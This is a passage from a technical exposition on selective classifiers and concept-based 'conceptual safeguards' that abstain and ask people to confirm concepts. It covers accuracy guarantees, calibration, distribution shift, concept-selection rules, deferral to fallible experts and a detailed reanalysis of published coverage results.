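The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer mistakes in n cases if the true error rate is b. A true error rate above b would make so few mistakes even less likely. The right side is δ divided by the number of rounds, because each round tests another threshold, which could look misleadingly good by chance.

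Suppose the target is 95% accuracy, with δ = 0.05. If none of the accepted cases are mistakes, the sum reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ. For a single threshold fixed in advance, 0.95ⁿ must be at most 0.05, which requires 59 accepted cases. With m = 1,000 there are ten rounds, so 0.95ⁿ must be at most 0.005, which requires 104 accepted cases, or 146 if one of them is a mistake. If the threshold accepts 500 cases, at most 12 may be wrong, so the measured accuracy must be at least 97.6% to guarantee 95%.

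These numbers are hard to reach with small concept datasets. The skin-lesion data that Joren and colleagues use contain 616 images. Suppose a designer reserved a fifth of them, about 123, for setting the threshold. For the algorithm to guarantee 95% accuracy, the classifier would have to accept at least 97 of the reserved images, almost four fifths, and classify them all correctly.

Geifman and El-Yaniv had about 5,000 labelled images for setting the threshold on CIFAR-10, so their guarantee reduced coverage only a little. For a target error of 1%, the chosen threshold had an error of 0.79% on those images and an upper limit of 0.99%, even with δ = 0.001. Coverage fell much more on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, coverage was only 21% for a target error of 2% and 45% for a target of 5%.

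A poor confidence score reduces coverage but leaves SGR's guarantee intact. Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that with a very poor score the computed limit can be far from the target, so the user has to check the limit SGR returns. Like Proposition 1, the guarantee concerns the average over accepted cases. It also applies only to the kind of cases used to set the threshold. If no person had confirmed a concept in any of those cases, the guarantee doesn't cover predictions made after a person confirms one.

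### The gap to an ideal selective classifier

Both methods choose a point on the accuracy-coverage curve. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare the curve itself with an ideal one to find out how much better it could be. The ideal classifier makes the same predictions but accepts all the correct ones before any of the wrong ones. If a is the full-coverage accuracy and c the coverage, its selective accuracy is 1 when c ≤ a, and a/c when c > a.

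In the earlier example of 1,000 lesions, the classifier had an accuracy of 80% at full coverage and a selective accuracy of 95% at 60% coverage. The ideal at 60% coverage is 100%, so the gap is five percentage points. At 90% coverage the ideal is 0.8/0.9, or about 89%, because even with a perfect ranking some of the accepted predictions would be wrong.

Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources. The examples in the last column show how each could arise in a conceptual safeguard.

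| Source | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The input doesn't determine the label | Two lesions look the same, but only one is a melanoma |
| Limits of the model | The classifier can't represent the best possible rule | The concepts omit a feature that matters for the diagnosis |
| Ranking error | Confidence doesn't follow the true chance of being right | Propagation gives 94% where the true probability is 79% |
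| Sampling error | Few labelled cases are available for setting and testing the threshold | A designer has 123 lesions for this purpose |
| Optimisation error and distribution shift | Training stops short of the best solution, or new cases differ from old ones | A clinic buys a different camera |

Rabanser and Papernot state that the gap is at most the sum of five corresponding terms, but their printed formula for the second term is flawed. The formula averages |η_h(x) − η(x)| over accepted inputs, where η(x) is the probability that the label is 1 and η_h(x) is the probability that the prediction is right. When the classifier predicts 1, these probabilities are equal, so their difference is zero no matter how bad the prediction is.

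For example, suppose 20% of lesions are melanomas, the photographs don't show which ones, and a classifier labels every lesion "melanoma" with random confidence scores. At 20% coverage its accuracy is 20% and the ideal is 100%. The gap is 80 points, but the terms for noise, model limits and ranking, as printed, add up to only 20. The bound holds again if the model-limits term is the best possible rule's accuracy minus the classifier's, which is 60 points here. The decomposition is therefore more useful for listing the causes of the gap than for calculating its size.

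The experiments support the list. On CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars, larger networks came closer to the ideal curve than a small one. Rabanser and Papernot also tested Gemma 3, a language model, on multiple-choice questions. The area between the ideal and actual curves was 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter version. For the smaller version, the area was 0.018 on the quarter of questions they classed as easiest and 0.316 on the quarter they classed as noisiest. They sorted the questions by how much people and language models agreed on the answers, so the noisiest quarter may include questions that are hard rather than noisy.

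### Calibration and the ranking of cases

At 60% coverage, a selective classifier accepts the 60% of cases with the highest confidence. Calibration that changes the confidence values but keeps their order leaves the same cases in that 60%, with the same predictions, so accuracy doesn't change. This is true at every coverage, so such calibration can't improve the accuracy-coverage curve. It only changes which value of τ gives each point on the curve, so it won't help a classifier that gives high confidence to cases it gets wrong.

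In his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) concluded that order-preserving calibration can't reduce the gap at all. His paper with Papernot qualifies this for temperature scaling, a common method that divides a network's raw scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. In one of the paper's examples, two inputs have confidences of 57.6% and 51.2% at T = 1, but 41.1% and 42.8% at T = 3. Such reversals are rare, and they can't happen with only two labels.

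Platt scaling can change how predictions rank by confidence even with two labels, because b moves all probabilities towards the same label. Suppose one lesion has ȳ = 0.15, which is 85% confidence in "not melanoma", and another has ȳ = 0.80, which is 80% confidence in "melanoma". With a = 1 and b = 0.5, these probabilities become about 0.23 and 0.87, so the second prediction is now more confident, at 87% against 77%. The order within each predicted label stays the same.

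In a conceptual safeguard, the effect of calibration also depends on where it takes place. Calibrating the concept detector changes the weights in the propagation formula, which affects each input differently and so can change the ranking and improve or worsen the curve. Using propagation instead of rounding also changes the ranking. With three concepts, rounding can produce at most eight label probabilities. Every input that rounds to (0, 0, 1) gets 0.73, so the gate has to accept all of them or none, whereas propagation can give them different probabilities. Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning, a calibration method that gives all the scores in an interval the same value, because it creates ties as rounding does.

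They compared several confidence scores on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling made the probabilities better calibrated but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five independently trained networks reduced the gap most, because the average ranks cases differently from any single network. They also trained a small network to predict the classifier's mistakes from its internal features. On CIFAR-100, this network predicted mistakes substantially better than an ordinary network's confidence scores did, with or without temperature scaling, but hardly better than those of the averaged networks. A designer could test a conceptual safeguard the same way. If a separate model can predict the safeguard's mistakes better than ȳ does, a better ranking is possible.

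### Distribution shift

Proposition 1 requires probabilities that are calibrated for the cases the system will see in use. SGR requires its labelled cases to come from the same distribution as those cases, so neither guarantee holds if the population changes.

Even a change in how common the disease is can be enough. Suppose a model is calibrated in a specialist clinic where 30% of lesions are melanomas, then used in a screening programme where 3% are. Melanomas look the same in both places, and so do harmless lesions. In the clinic, a probability of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. In the screening programme the prior odds are about 14 times lower, so the correct odds are about 0.65 to 1 and the correct probability is 39%. The gate still predicts melanoma for these lesions, and most of those predictions are wrong.

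Rabanser and Papernot tested shifts on synthetic data that they rotated, stretched and moved, on CIFAR-10 photographs with added blur, noise and other distortions, and on tissue images for cancer detection from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The accuracy-coverage curve fell further below the ideal as the shift grew stronger. Confidence no longer separated easy inputs from hard ones, so the classifier made confident mistakes. Abstention is therefore least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, where users may most expect it to protect them. Rabanser and Papernot recommend combining abstention with methods that detect shifts.

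Confirmation helps more when a shift affects the concept detector than when it affects the front-end model. A new camera may cause errors in the concept detector while the relation between concepts and diagnosis stays the same. A person who checks the concepts then supplies correct inputs to a front-end model that still works. If the disease has become rarer, the front-end model itself is wrong, and checking every concept doesn't fix it. Either way, people check concepts only on cases where the gate abstains, so they never see the confident mistakes.

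To find those mistakes, a clinic has to check some accepted cases as well. It can keep τ fixed, draw a random sample of predictions at the new site and compare them with the true diagnoses. If the sample has 59 predictions and all are correct, then by the calculation above the clinic can be 95% confident that the error rate there is at most 5%.

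## Choosing which concepts a person should check

After a conceptual safeguard abstains, a person could take longer to check all 17 skin-lesion concepts or all 112 bird concepts than to diagnose the lesion or name the bird. The safeguard therefore needs a rule for picking the few concepts whose true values are most likely to let it make a prediction.

### Confirmation and intervention

Koh and colleagues use "intervention" for any edit to the concept values inside a model. Joren and colleagues use "confirmation" for a narrower procedure, in which people report the actual values of concepts, and only for inputs on which the classifier has abstained. A radiologist who sets "bone spur" to absent just to see how the severity grade would change is intervening but not confirming. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) count confirmation and manipulation as two types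 of intervention. In manipulation, the user edits the input itself, for example by enhancing faint dots in a photograph so that the detector picks them up.

### The gain from one confirmation

The system has to rank the concepts before anyone knows their values. For each concept it can compute two label probabilities: ȳ₁, which applies if the person finds the concept present, and ȳ₀, which applies if the person finds it absent. All other concepts keep their current probabilities. Writing q for the detector's probability that the concept is present, Joren and colleagues define the gain as the variance of the label probability after the check:

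Gain = q(1 − q)(ȳ₁ − ȳ₀)²

To derive this, write D for ȳ₁ − ȳ₀. The propagation formula averages over both values of the concept, so the current label probability is ȳ = qȳ₁ + (1 − q)ȳ₀. With probability q the person finds the concept present, and ȳ changes by (1 − q)D. With probability 1 − q the person finds it absent, and ȳ changes by −qD. The variance is the average of the squared changes:

q(1 − q)²D² + (1 − q)q²D² = q(1 − q)D²

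(Joren and colleagues print the formula a second time with explanatory labels, but that version omits the brackets and the square. Only the first version is a variance.)

The gain is zero if the detector is already certain of the concept or if the concept has no effect on the label. It also equals the expected fall in ȳ(1 − ȳ), which is 0.25 when both labels are equally likely and 0 when the label is certain. A check with a high gain therefore makes the label more certain on average, although a particular answer can make it less certain.

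In the earlier three-concept example, where the label probability is 0.64, the gains are:

| Concept | q | ȳ if present | ȳ if absent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.0016 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.065 |

The person should check concept 3 first. Concept 2 is just as uncertain, since 0.3 and 0.7 are equally far from 0.5, but concept 3 has more influence on the label. At τ = 0.3, the classifier stops abstaining whether the person finds concept 3 present or absent. At τ = 0.2, the gate requires a probability above 0.80 or below 0.20, so the classifier stops abstaining only if concept 3 is present.

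The product formula can badly misestimate the gain when concepts depend on one another. In the dark-patch example, the gate would abstain at τ = 0.05, and the formula gives a gain of 0.006 for checking the streaks. With the true probabilities, the gain is about 0.15, or 25 times as large.

### Spending a budget across many cases

A clinic usually has many abstentions to resolve and limited time. Joren and colleagues assign each concept a cost, which can reflect the time or expertise needed to check it, and set a confirmation budget for the whole batch. The expertise needed can vary widely within one task. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* gives the example of chest X-rays, where a non-expert can spot a fracture or a medical device, identifying an enlarged heart requires a nurse or physician, and some findings require a radiologist.

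The selection algorithm by Joren and colleagues works as follows:

1. Compute the gain of every concept on every case where the classifier abstained.
2. Add the case and concept with the highest remaining gain to the list of checks.
3. Subtract the cost of that concept from the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out or no concepts are left.

The algorithm finishes the list before anyone answers a question, so a dermatologist can work through it at any time without the system running alongside. Because all the cases share one budget, the effort goes where the gains are largest. (It may therefore also go unevenly to different groups of patients.)

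Fixing the list in advance can waste checks. Suppose the budget allows two checks, case A is the three-concept example, and the best concept in case B has a gain of 0.01. The algorithm lists concepts 3 and 2 of case A. At τ = 0.3, checking concept 3 always ends the abstention in case A, so checking concept 2 adds no coverage, and case B gets no check.

An extra check can make the gate withdraw a prediction. At τ = 0.2, finding concept 3 present raises the label probability to 0.81, and the gate predicts 1. If the person then finds concept 2 absent, the probability falls to 0.75 and the gate abstains again. The second probability uses more information, so abstaining is correct, but the person has done two checks and the case still has no label.

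The gains also change with each answer. Concept 2 starts with a gain of 0.015, which falls to 0.009 if concept 3 is present and rises to 0.032 if concept 3 is absent. The algorithm uses 0.015 in both cases.

The algorithm subtracts each check's cost from the budget but ranks checks by gain alone. Suppose one check takes a radiologist ten minutes and has a gain of 0.06, while ten other checks take one minute each and have gains of 0.05. Given ten minutes, the algorithm spends them all on the radiologist's check, although the ten short checks have a combined gain of 0.5. As printed, the algorithm also stops only when the remaining budget is below zero, so it can exceed the budget by up to the cost of one check.

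Scoring concepts one at a time can miss concepts that matter only in combination. Suppose swelling in exactly one knee means a 98% probability of injury, and swelling in both knees or neither means 2%. If the detector gives each knee a 50% probability of being swollen, the label probability is 50%. It stays at 50% after a person checks one knee, whatever the answer, so both concepts have a gain of zero, even though checking both would move the probability to 2% or 98%. A decision tree or a neural network can represent this pattern, but the logistic regression that Joren and colleagues use as a front-end model can't, because in it each concept always pushes the label in the same direction.

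### Choosing again after each answer

Skirzyński and colleagues, who include one of the inventors of conceptual safeguards, use a different scoring rule in their automation tests:

Score = q(1 − q) · |ȳ₁ − ȳ₀| / cost

The numerator is half the average size of the change in the label probability. A person checks the concept with the highest score. The system then inserts the answer and recomputes the label probability and all the scores. Checking stops when the label probability leaves the abstention band (the range from τ to 1 − τ), when no remaining concept would change the label probability, or when the person has done the maximum number of checks for that case.

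This rule avoids checks on cases that already have a label and favours checks that take less effort, but a person has to answer them while the system is running. The limit also applies to each case separately, so the rule doesn't move effort from cases that would need many checks to cases that would need one.

Skirzyński and colleagues say that they follow Joren and colleagues, but their score doesn't square the difference, and this can change the order. Suppose a case has a label probability of 0.40, τ is 0.1, and all checks cost the same:

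| Concept | q | ȳ if present | ȳ if absent | Gain (squared) | Score (not squared) | Chance that one check ends the abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.023 | 0.075 | 0% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.032 | 0.054 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0% |

Squaring gives more weight to large but unlikely changes, so the gain ranks B above A, while the unsquared score does the reverse. Both rank C first, although only B can end the abstention with a single check. Neither formula includes τ. A rule that maximised the chance of leaving the abstention band would choose B, but in the many cases where no single answer is enough, it would score every concept zero and give no guidance.

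For models that always output a label, Skirzyński and colleagues use a score they call responsiveness, which is the probability that a person's answers about a set of concepts will change the predicted label. Because the score is calculated for the set as a whole, it would identify the two knees in the swelling example. They ask for checks only if the best set has a responsiveness above 0.2. The search takes a lot of computation when there are many concepts. With the 112 bird concepts, there are 227,920 possible sets of three, each with eight combinations of answers.

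### Earlier selection rules

Researchers had compared ways of choosing concepts before conceptual safeguards existed, using models that label every input. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested six rules on bird photographs, skin images and synthetic data:

| Rule | Concept to correct first |
|---|---|
| Random | Any concept, with equal probability |
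| Concept uncertainty | The one whose probability is closest to 0.5 |
| Concept error | The one whose estimate is furthest from its true value |
| Contribution | The one that contributes most to the current output, measured by its value times the gradient |
| Expected change | The one expected to change the label probabilities most |
| Expected uncertainty decrease | The one expected to reduce the entropy of the label most |

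The concept-error rule requires the true values, so it is unusable in practice, but it indicates how much better a usable rule could be. On the bird photographs, halving the label error took 43 corrections in random order and 12 with the uncertainty rule. On the skin images, the expected-change rule did best, though its lead over random selection was smaller.

The number of checks also depends on whether a person checks concepts one at a time or in groups. The bird concepts form 28 groups, and a person who looks at a wing can settle every concept about its colour at once. When Shin and colleagues corrected whole groups, random selection needed 11 groups to halve the error and the uncertainty rule needed seven. The designer of a conceptual safeguard could likewise ask fewer questions by using a single question for a category such as wing colour.

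The last two rules in the table are the closest to the gain formula, which measures the same kind of improvement but uses ȳ(1 − ȳ) instead of entropy. With uncertainty propagation, the two rules are identical because both equal the mutual information between the concept and the label. In the standard set-up, Shin and colleagues insert concept probabilities directly into the front-end model. The two rules can then disagree because the average of the two possible outcomes differs from the current prediction.

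Rules that look ahead to the label need more computation. For k concepts, the expected-change rule runs the front-end model 2k + 2 times, compared with once for the uncertainty rule. Shin and colleagues found that random selection can be better if a human check takes very little time compared with running the model, but they consider this unrealistic where experts do the checking. A conceptual safeguard needs still more computation, because each of those runs becomes an average over many combinations of concept values.

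*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* introduced a policy called CooP, which chooses a new concept after every answer. It scores each concept by

α · uncertainty + β · influence − γ · cost

Uncertainty is the entropy of the concept probability, and influence measures how much the concept affects the predicted label. CooP rescales each part to between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights on a small validation set. With five questions per case, it was 5–10% more accurate than competing methods on birds, chest X-rays and knee X-rays. Some of those methods asked about the concepts in the same order for every image.

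The influence formula needs a correction before a conceptual safeguard can use it. As printed, it averages the label probability over the two possible answers, subtracts the current label probability, and only then takes the absolute value. With uncertainty propagation, that average equals the current label probability, so the formula gives every concept an influence of zero.

The formula can also mislead when the front-end model takes concept probabilities directly, as it does in CooP. In the three-concept example, inserting the probabilities directly gives a label probability of 0.69. Checking concept 3 changes it to 0.85 or 0.21, and checking concept 2 changes it to 0.90 or 0.55. The printed formula gives an influence of 0.034 for concept 3 and 0.035 for concept 2. Since the two concepts are equally uncertain, CooP would select concept 2 first if the costs are equal, even though checking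 concept 3 changes the label probability much more. Taking the absolute value of each change before averaging gives 0.25 for concept 3 and 0.16 for concept 2. This version also matches the paper's verbal description of influence, so the printed formula may be a mistake.

### When the person is wrong

All of these rules treat the person's answer as the truth. Joren and colleagues justify this by limiting their method to concepts that the person can detect correctly. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Barker and colleagues (2023) study people who may be unsure of the concepts. They recruited annotators online through Prolific, and also simulated fallible answers from the bird data, whose original annotators had recorded how certain they were.

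A single unreliable check can break the accuracy guarantee. Suppose the person in the three-concept example is right about concept 3 in 80% of cases, whether it is present or absent. The detector gives the concept a probability of 0.7. If the person reports that it is absent, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is actually present:

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37

The correct label probability is then 0.46. Confirmation sets the concept to 0 instead, which gives 0.25, so at τ = 0.3 the gate predicts 0. Only 54% of such predictions are right, although the threshold should guarantee at least 70%. If the person reports that the concept is present, the correct label probability is 0.75 and the system computes 0.81, which does much less harm.

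The propagation formula accepts any probability, so an unsure dermatologist could enter a 20% probability of irregular vessels instead of 0%. This helps only if the dermatologist's probabilities are well calibrated. The entered value also replaces the detector's estimate, whereas the calculation above combines that estimate with the dermatologist's answer.

Skirzyński and colleagues measured the effect of unreliable answers on a synthetic task in which a model sorts pictures of robots into two types. They simulated an expert who is right about each concept 80% of the time. With a complete set of concepts, the model's accuracy was:

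| Checks per robot | Perfect answers | Simulated expert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Up to 1 | 91.8% | 88.6% |
| Up to 3 | 91.8% | 86.6% |
| All | 92.0% | 86.0% |

The simulated expert's first check helped, but further checks undid part of the improvement. A likely reason is that the later checks included concepts that the detector already identified with more than 80% accuracy, so the expert made more errors on them than the detector had.

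A checker's average accuracy can also be misleading. Skirzyński and colleagues had a language model answer the same questions, and it too was right about 80% of the time. Averaged over their two human-defined concept sets, the simulated expert achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect answers would have brought, and the language model only 11%. The language model did no better than chance at judging whether a robot had knees, the concept that needed correction most often. A clinic would therefore need to know how accurate its staff are on the concepts the system asks about.

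Users who can change a model's concept values may do so for reasons other than correcting errors. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) describes two user studies, one with experts and one with lay people. The experts' interventions were split almost evenly between correcting errors and adjusting features for other reasons. Among lay participants with an accurate model, nearly 75% of interventions were such adjustments, which the researchers interpret as attempts to understand the model. Participants with an inaccurate model intervened more often and also reversed more of their changes.

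If a conceptual safeguard recorded such adjustments as confirmations, it would treat a guess or an experiment as a fact about the patient. An interface could prevent this with separate controls for exploring the model and for reporting what the person sees. Participants in both studies also made fewer interventions over time. The researchers think fading novelty may explain part of the decline, but lay participants still intervened more often when the concept predictions were wrong. A clinic that relies on people to answer long lists of questions would have to watch for a similar decline.

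### Learning when to ask a fallible person

*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to decide when a person is more likely than the model to be right. Each concept detector has an additional output, "defer", which hands that concept to a person. The model that predicts the label from the concepts can also defer. The approach comes from learning to defer, a field in which a model learns which cases to handle itself and which to hand to a person.

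For each concept and each label, the ideal training objective charges the system as follows:

- If the model answers, the charge is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise.
- If the person answers, the charge is λ, plus 1 if the person makes a mistake.

The system should therefore defer when the person's chance of being right about a concept exceeds the detector's by more than λ. If the detector has a 70% chance of being right and the person has an 80% chance, the system should defer when λ is below 0.1. If the detector has a 95% chance, the system should never defer to that person.

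Standard training methods can't minimise this objective, because a small change in the model's parameters usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged. Pugnana and colleagues replace it with a smooth loss function. For each training example, the loss rewards the correct answer, and also "defer" if the person's recorded answer was correct. They prove that minimising this loss also minimises the original objective if the concept and label predictors are trained independently and share no parameters. The training data must include human answers as well as the true concepts and labels.

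The tests used three datasets with simulated or previously recorded human answers. On synthetic data with a person who was always right, the system deferred every case to the person when λ was below 0.05, since asking carried almost no penalty. It labelled about 30% of cases itself at λ = 0.05 and 83% at λ = 0.15. Its accuracy fell as λ rose but stayed above that of an ordinary concept bottleneck model.

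The second dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 10,000 small photographs with recorded human labels. Pugnana and colleagues added concepts that can't distinguish some of the categories, such as cats and deer. They treated people as always right about the concepts, but used the recorded human labels, which contain mistakes, for the final category. With no charge for deferring, the results were:

| Version | Accuracy |
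|---|---|
| Can defer concepts and labels | 98.4% |
| Can defer labels only | 91.9% |
| Can defer concepts only | 90.7% |
| No concepts, can defer labels | 94.7% |

The full version still labelled about 82% of the photographs itself. Being able to defer the label helped because correct concepts alone can't separate some of the categories, as with the cats and dogs earlier.

For the bird photographs, Pugnana and colleagues generated unreliable concept answers at random from the uncertainty that the original annotators had recorded, but assumed that people always knew the species. Letting the system defer concepts as well as labels then brought no clear improvement over deferring only labels, and concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%. They conclude that there is no advantage in deferring concepts to people who may get them wrong.

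That conclusion holds on average across all photographs, but individual cases can still benefit. In one example, the system deferred five of the 112 concepts in a photograph of a sparrow. Grass partly covered the bird's underparts, and its back was barely visible. Some of the simulated answers were wrong, but together they corrected the system's identification of the species.

Pugnana and colleagues assume a single expert and apply the same penalty λ to checking a concept as to checking a label, though they acknowledge that concepts should be easier to check. They also treat the concepts as independent of one another. Their experiments don't show how the system would perform with a person whose mistakes differ from those in the training data.

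The deferral rule and the gain formula leave out different things. Pugnana and colleagues train each concept detector separately from the label predictor, so a detector may defer a concept that has almost no influence on the label. Joren and colleagues account for influence on the label but not for the person's accuracy. If a clinic knows that a person is right about a concept with probability a, whether it is present or absent, it can include both by using the variance of the label probability that Bayes' rule gives after the answer:

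Gain = q²(1 − q)²(2a − 1)²(ȳ₁ − ȳ₀)² / (r(1 − r)), where r = qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)

Here r is the probability that the person reports the concept as present. The gain is unchanged when a = 1 and falls to zero when a = 0.5, where the person is only guessing. For concept 3 in the three-concept example, the gain drops from 0.065 to 0.021 if the person is right 80% of the time. That is still more than the 0.015 gained from a perfect answer about concept 2, so concept 3 remains the better one to check.

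## What the experiments show about coverage

Joren and colleagues tested conceptual safeguards on six tasks, each with two possible labels. Two tasks use photographs of skin lesions and 17 concepts. In one, the classifier predicts whether the lesion is melanoma, and in the other, whether it is cancer (melanoma or basal cell carcinoma). Two more use bird photographs and 112 concepts. The classifier predicts whether the bird is a warbler in one and whether it is a flycatcher in the other. The last two are synthetic tasks that use the three concepts and the logistic formula from the worked example above, and differ in how much random error the concepts contain.

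### The systems compared

For the photographs, Joren and colleagues used Inception V3, a ready-made image-recognition network, to turn each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and trained the concept detectors on the embeddings. The front-end model is a logistic regression. They compared five systems:

- The end-to-end network predicts the label directly, without concepts, and gets no human help.
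- The plain bottleneck uses the concept detectors and the front-end model without uncertainty propagation.
- The safeguard uses the same two parts with uncertainty propagation.
- The plain bottleneck with random checks also has a person confirm randomly chosen concepts.
- The safeguard with targeted checks has a person confirm the concepts with the highest gain.

The confirmation budgets were 0, 10, 20 and 50%. No people took part. Instead, each check replaced the detector's probability with the concept value in the dataset. On the bird photographs, this makes a check more informative than a real person's answer, because the concept values describe the species rather than the individual photograph. A check can therefore reveal a wing colour that the photograph doesn't show.

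### What τ and the budget mean

The results tables list coverage at several values of τ, which could mean two things. It could be the coverage of a selection gate with threshold τ, or the largest coverage at which accuracy on the test images is still at least 1 − τ. One can test both readings on the synthetic data. With three concepts, the detectors can distinguish only eight kinds of input, so it is possible to calculate how often each kind occurs and how often its prediction is right. For the less noisy synthetic task, a safeguard without checks should have the following coverage:

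| τ | If τ is the gate's threshold | If 1 − τ is the accuracy target | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 21.0% | 32.2% | 32.3% |
| 0.15 | 32.2% | 43.4% | 43.6% |
| 0.20 | 43.4% | 80.3% | 80.4% |

The accuracy target fits all four values. The term "performance thresholds", used for the values of τ in a 2023 preprint by Joren and colleagues, supports this reading. In these results, τ = 0.05 most likely means a 95% accuracy target and τ = 0.1 a 90% target.

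The calculation assumes that the noise replaces a quarter of the concept values with a random 0 or 1, which changes 12.5% of them. The paper describes flipping each value with a probability of 25%, but under that description neither reading fits the reported numbers. The concepts in the noisier task, where the flip probability would be 75%, would also be no harder to detect than at 25%, because a detector could learn to predict the opposite value.

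The number of test images can also be inferred from the percentages. Every flycatcher result is a whole number of images out of 52 (84.6% is 44 of 52, for example). The same reasoning suggests 70 test images for melanoma, 82 for skin cancer and 150 for warblers, though multiples of all four numbers would also fit. These counts are well below the 20% of each dataset that Joren and colleagues report setting aside, which would be 123 lesions or almost 1,200 birds. Part of the difference for the lesions may come from balancing the classes, which involved discarding images from the larger class.

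The paper is unclear about what the budget is a share of. The text speaks of confirming 20% of examples, but the selection algorithm charges for each concept, and the preprint allows either. The flycatcher results rule out a share of images:

1. Without checks, the safeguard can't reach 80% accuracy on all 52 images, so it gets at least 11 wrong.
2. With a 10% budget and targeted checks, it reaches 95% accuracy on all 52, so it gets at most two wrong.
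3. A check changes the prediction only for the image concerned, so the checks must have covered at least nine images. Ten per cent of 52 is only five.

The budget is therefore probably a share of the individual concept values. A 20% budget would mean about 22 checks per image on the bird tasks and between three and four on the skin-lesion tasks.

### Coverage with a 20% budget

The published results for a 20% budget are:

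| Task | Target accuracy | End-to-end network | Plain bottleneck | Safeguard | Plain bottleneck, random checks | Safeguard, targeted checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warbler | 95% | 86.0% | 17.3% | 74.0% | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| Warbler | 90% | 100% | 74.0% | 87.3% | 89.3% | 100% |
| Flycatcher | 95% | 0% | 26.9% | 0% | 46.2% | 84.6% |
| Flycatcher | 90% | 82.7% | 44.2% | 36.5% | 46.2% | 100% |
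| Melanoma | 95% | 0% | 0% | 4.3% | 8.6% | 52.9% |
| Melanoma | 90% | 0% | 0% | 14.3% | 8.6% | 72.9% |
| Skin cancer | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.1% | 0% |
| Skin cancer | 90% | 0% | 0% | 36.6% | 15.9% | 39.0% |
| Synthetic, less noise | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Synthetic, less noise | 90% | 32.3% | 32.3% | 32.3% | 33.9% | 44.7% |
| Synthetic, more noise | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Synthetic, more noise | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11.2% |

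The safeguard with targeted checks has the highest coverage in almost every row. On melanoma with a 90% target, the plain bottleneck labels no images, random checks raise its coverage to 8.6%, and the safeguard with targeted checks reaches 72.9%. But the last two systems differ in both how they handle uncertainty and which concepts a person checks, so this comparison can't show which change helped.

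### Propagation and targeting separately

Without checks, the safeguard differs from the plain bottleneck only in that it propagates uncertainty. At the 90% target, propagation raised coverage from 74.0% to 87.3% on warblers, from 0% to 14.3% on melanoma and from 0% to 36.6% on skin cancer. It made no difference on the synthetic tasks. On flycatchers it lowered coverage, from 44.2% to 36.5% at the 90% target and from 26.9% to 0% at the 95% target.

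The fall in the safeguard's coverage to 0% at the 95% target depends on a single image. The plain bottleneck's 26.9% coverage is 14 of 52 images, and it must have labelled all 14 correctly to reach 95% accuracy. The safeguard labelled 19 images at the 90% target but none at the 95% target, so it must have been right on 18 of the 19, or 94.7%. One more correct prediction would have given it higher coverage than the plain bottleneck at the 95% target.

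To isolate the effect of targeting, one needs a safeguard with random checks. The published tables leave this system out, but the preprint includes it. The preprint also has two further bird tasks, which ask whether a bird belongs to one of the ten most common groups in the data or to one of the 60 rarest. The percentages for these tasks fit a test set of 599 images. With a 20% budget and a 90% target, coverage was:

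| Task | Plain bottleneck, random checks | Safeguard, random checks | Safeguard, targeted checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warbler | 89.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Flycatcher | 46.2% | 63.5% | 100% |
| Melanoma | 8.6% | 37.1% | 68.6% |
| Skin cancer | 15.9% | 17.1% | 54.9% |
| Common birds | 16.0% | 22.7% | 52.1% |
| Rare birds | 15.0% | 19.5% | 51.1% |

The tasks with common and rare birds are the most informative because they have the most test images. On these, propagation raised coverage by five to seven percentage points and targeting by about 30. Propagation added more than targeting when Joren and colleagues had the systems sort birds into many types instead of two classes, again with a 20% budget. Propagation raised coverage at the 95% target from 3.7% to 44.7%, and targeting then raised it to 77.3%.

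Targeted checks don't always improve coverage. On warblers at the 95% target, the safeguard reached 94.7% coverage with random checks and 90.0% with targeted checks, a difference of seven images.

Joren and colleagues found that doubling the budget for checks from 10% to 20% usually raised coverage more than improving the concept detectors by replacing logistic regression with small neural networks.

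### How reliable the numbers are

For flycatchers at the 95% target, targeted checks gave 100% coverage with a 10% budget, 84.6% with 20% and 100% with 50%, although coverage should generally rise with the budget. A single image can cause such a drop, because two mistakes among 52 images give an accuracy of 96.2%, while a third lowers it to 94.2%, which is below the target and prevents full coverage. On the two preprint tasks with 599 test images, coverage with targeted checks never fell as the budget grew.

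The preprint and the published paper also report different results for the skin lesions. At the 95% target with a 20% budget, targeted checks gave 61.4% coverage on melanoma in the preprint and 52.9% in the published paper. On skin cancer, coverage was 32.9% in the preprint and 0% in the published paper. The bird results for targeted checks at that budget are identical in both versions.

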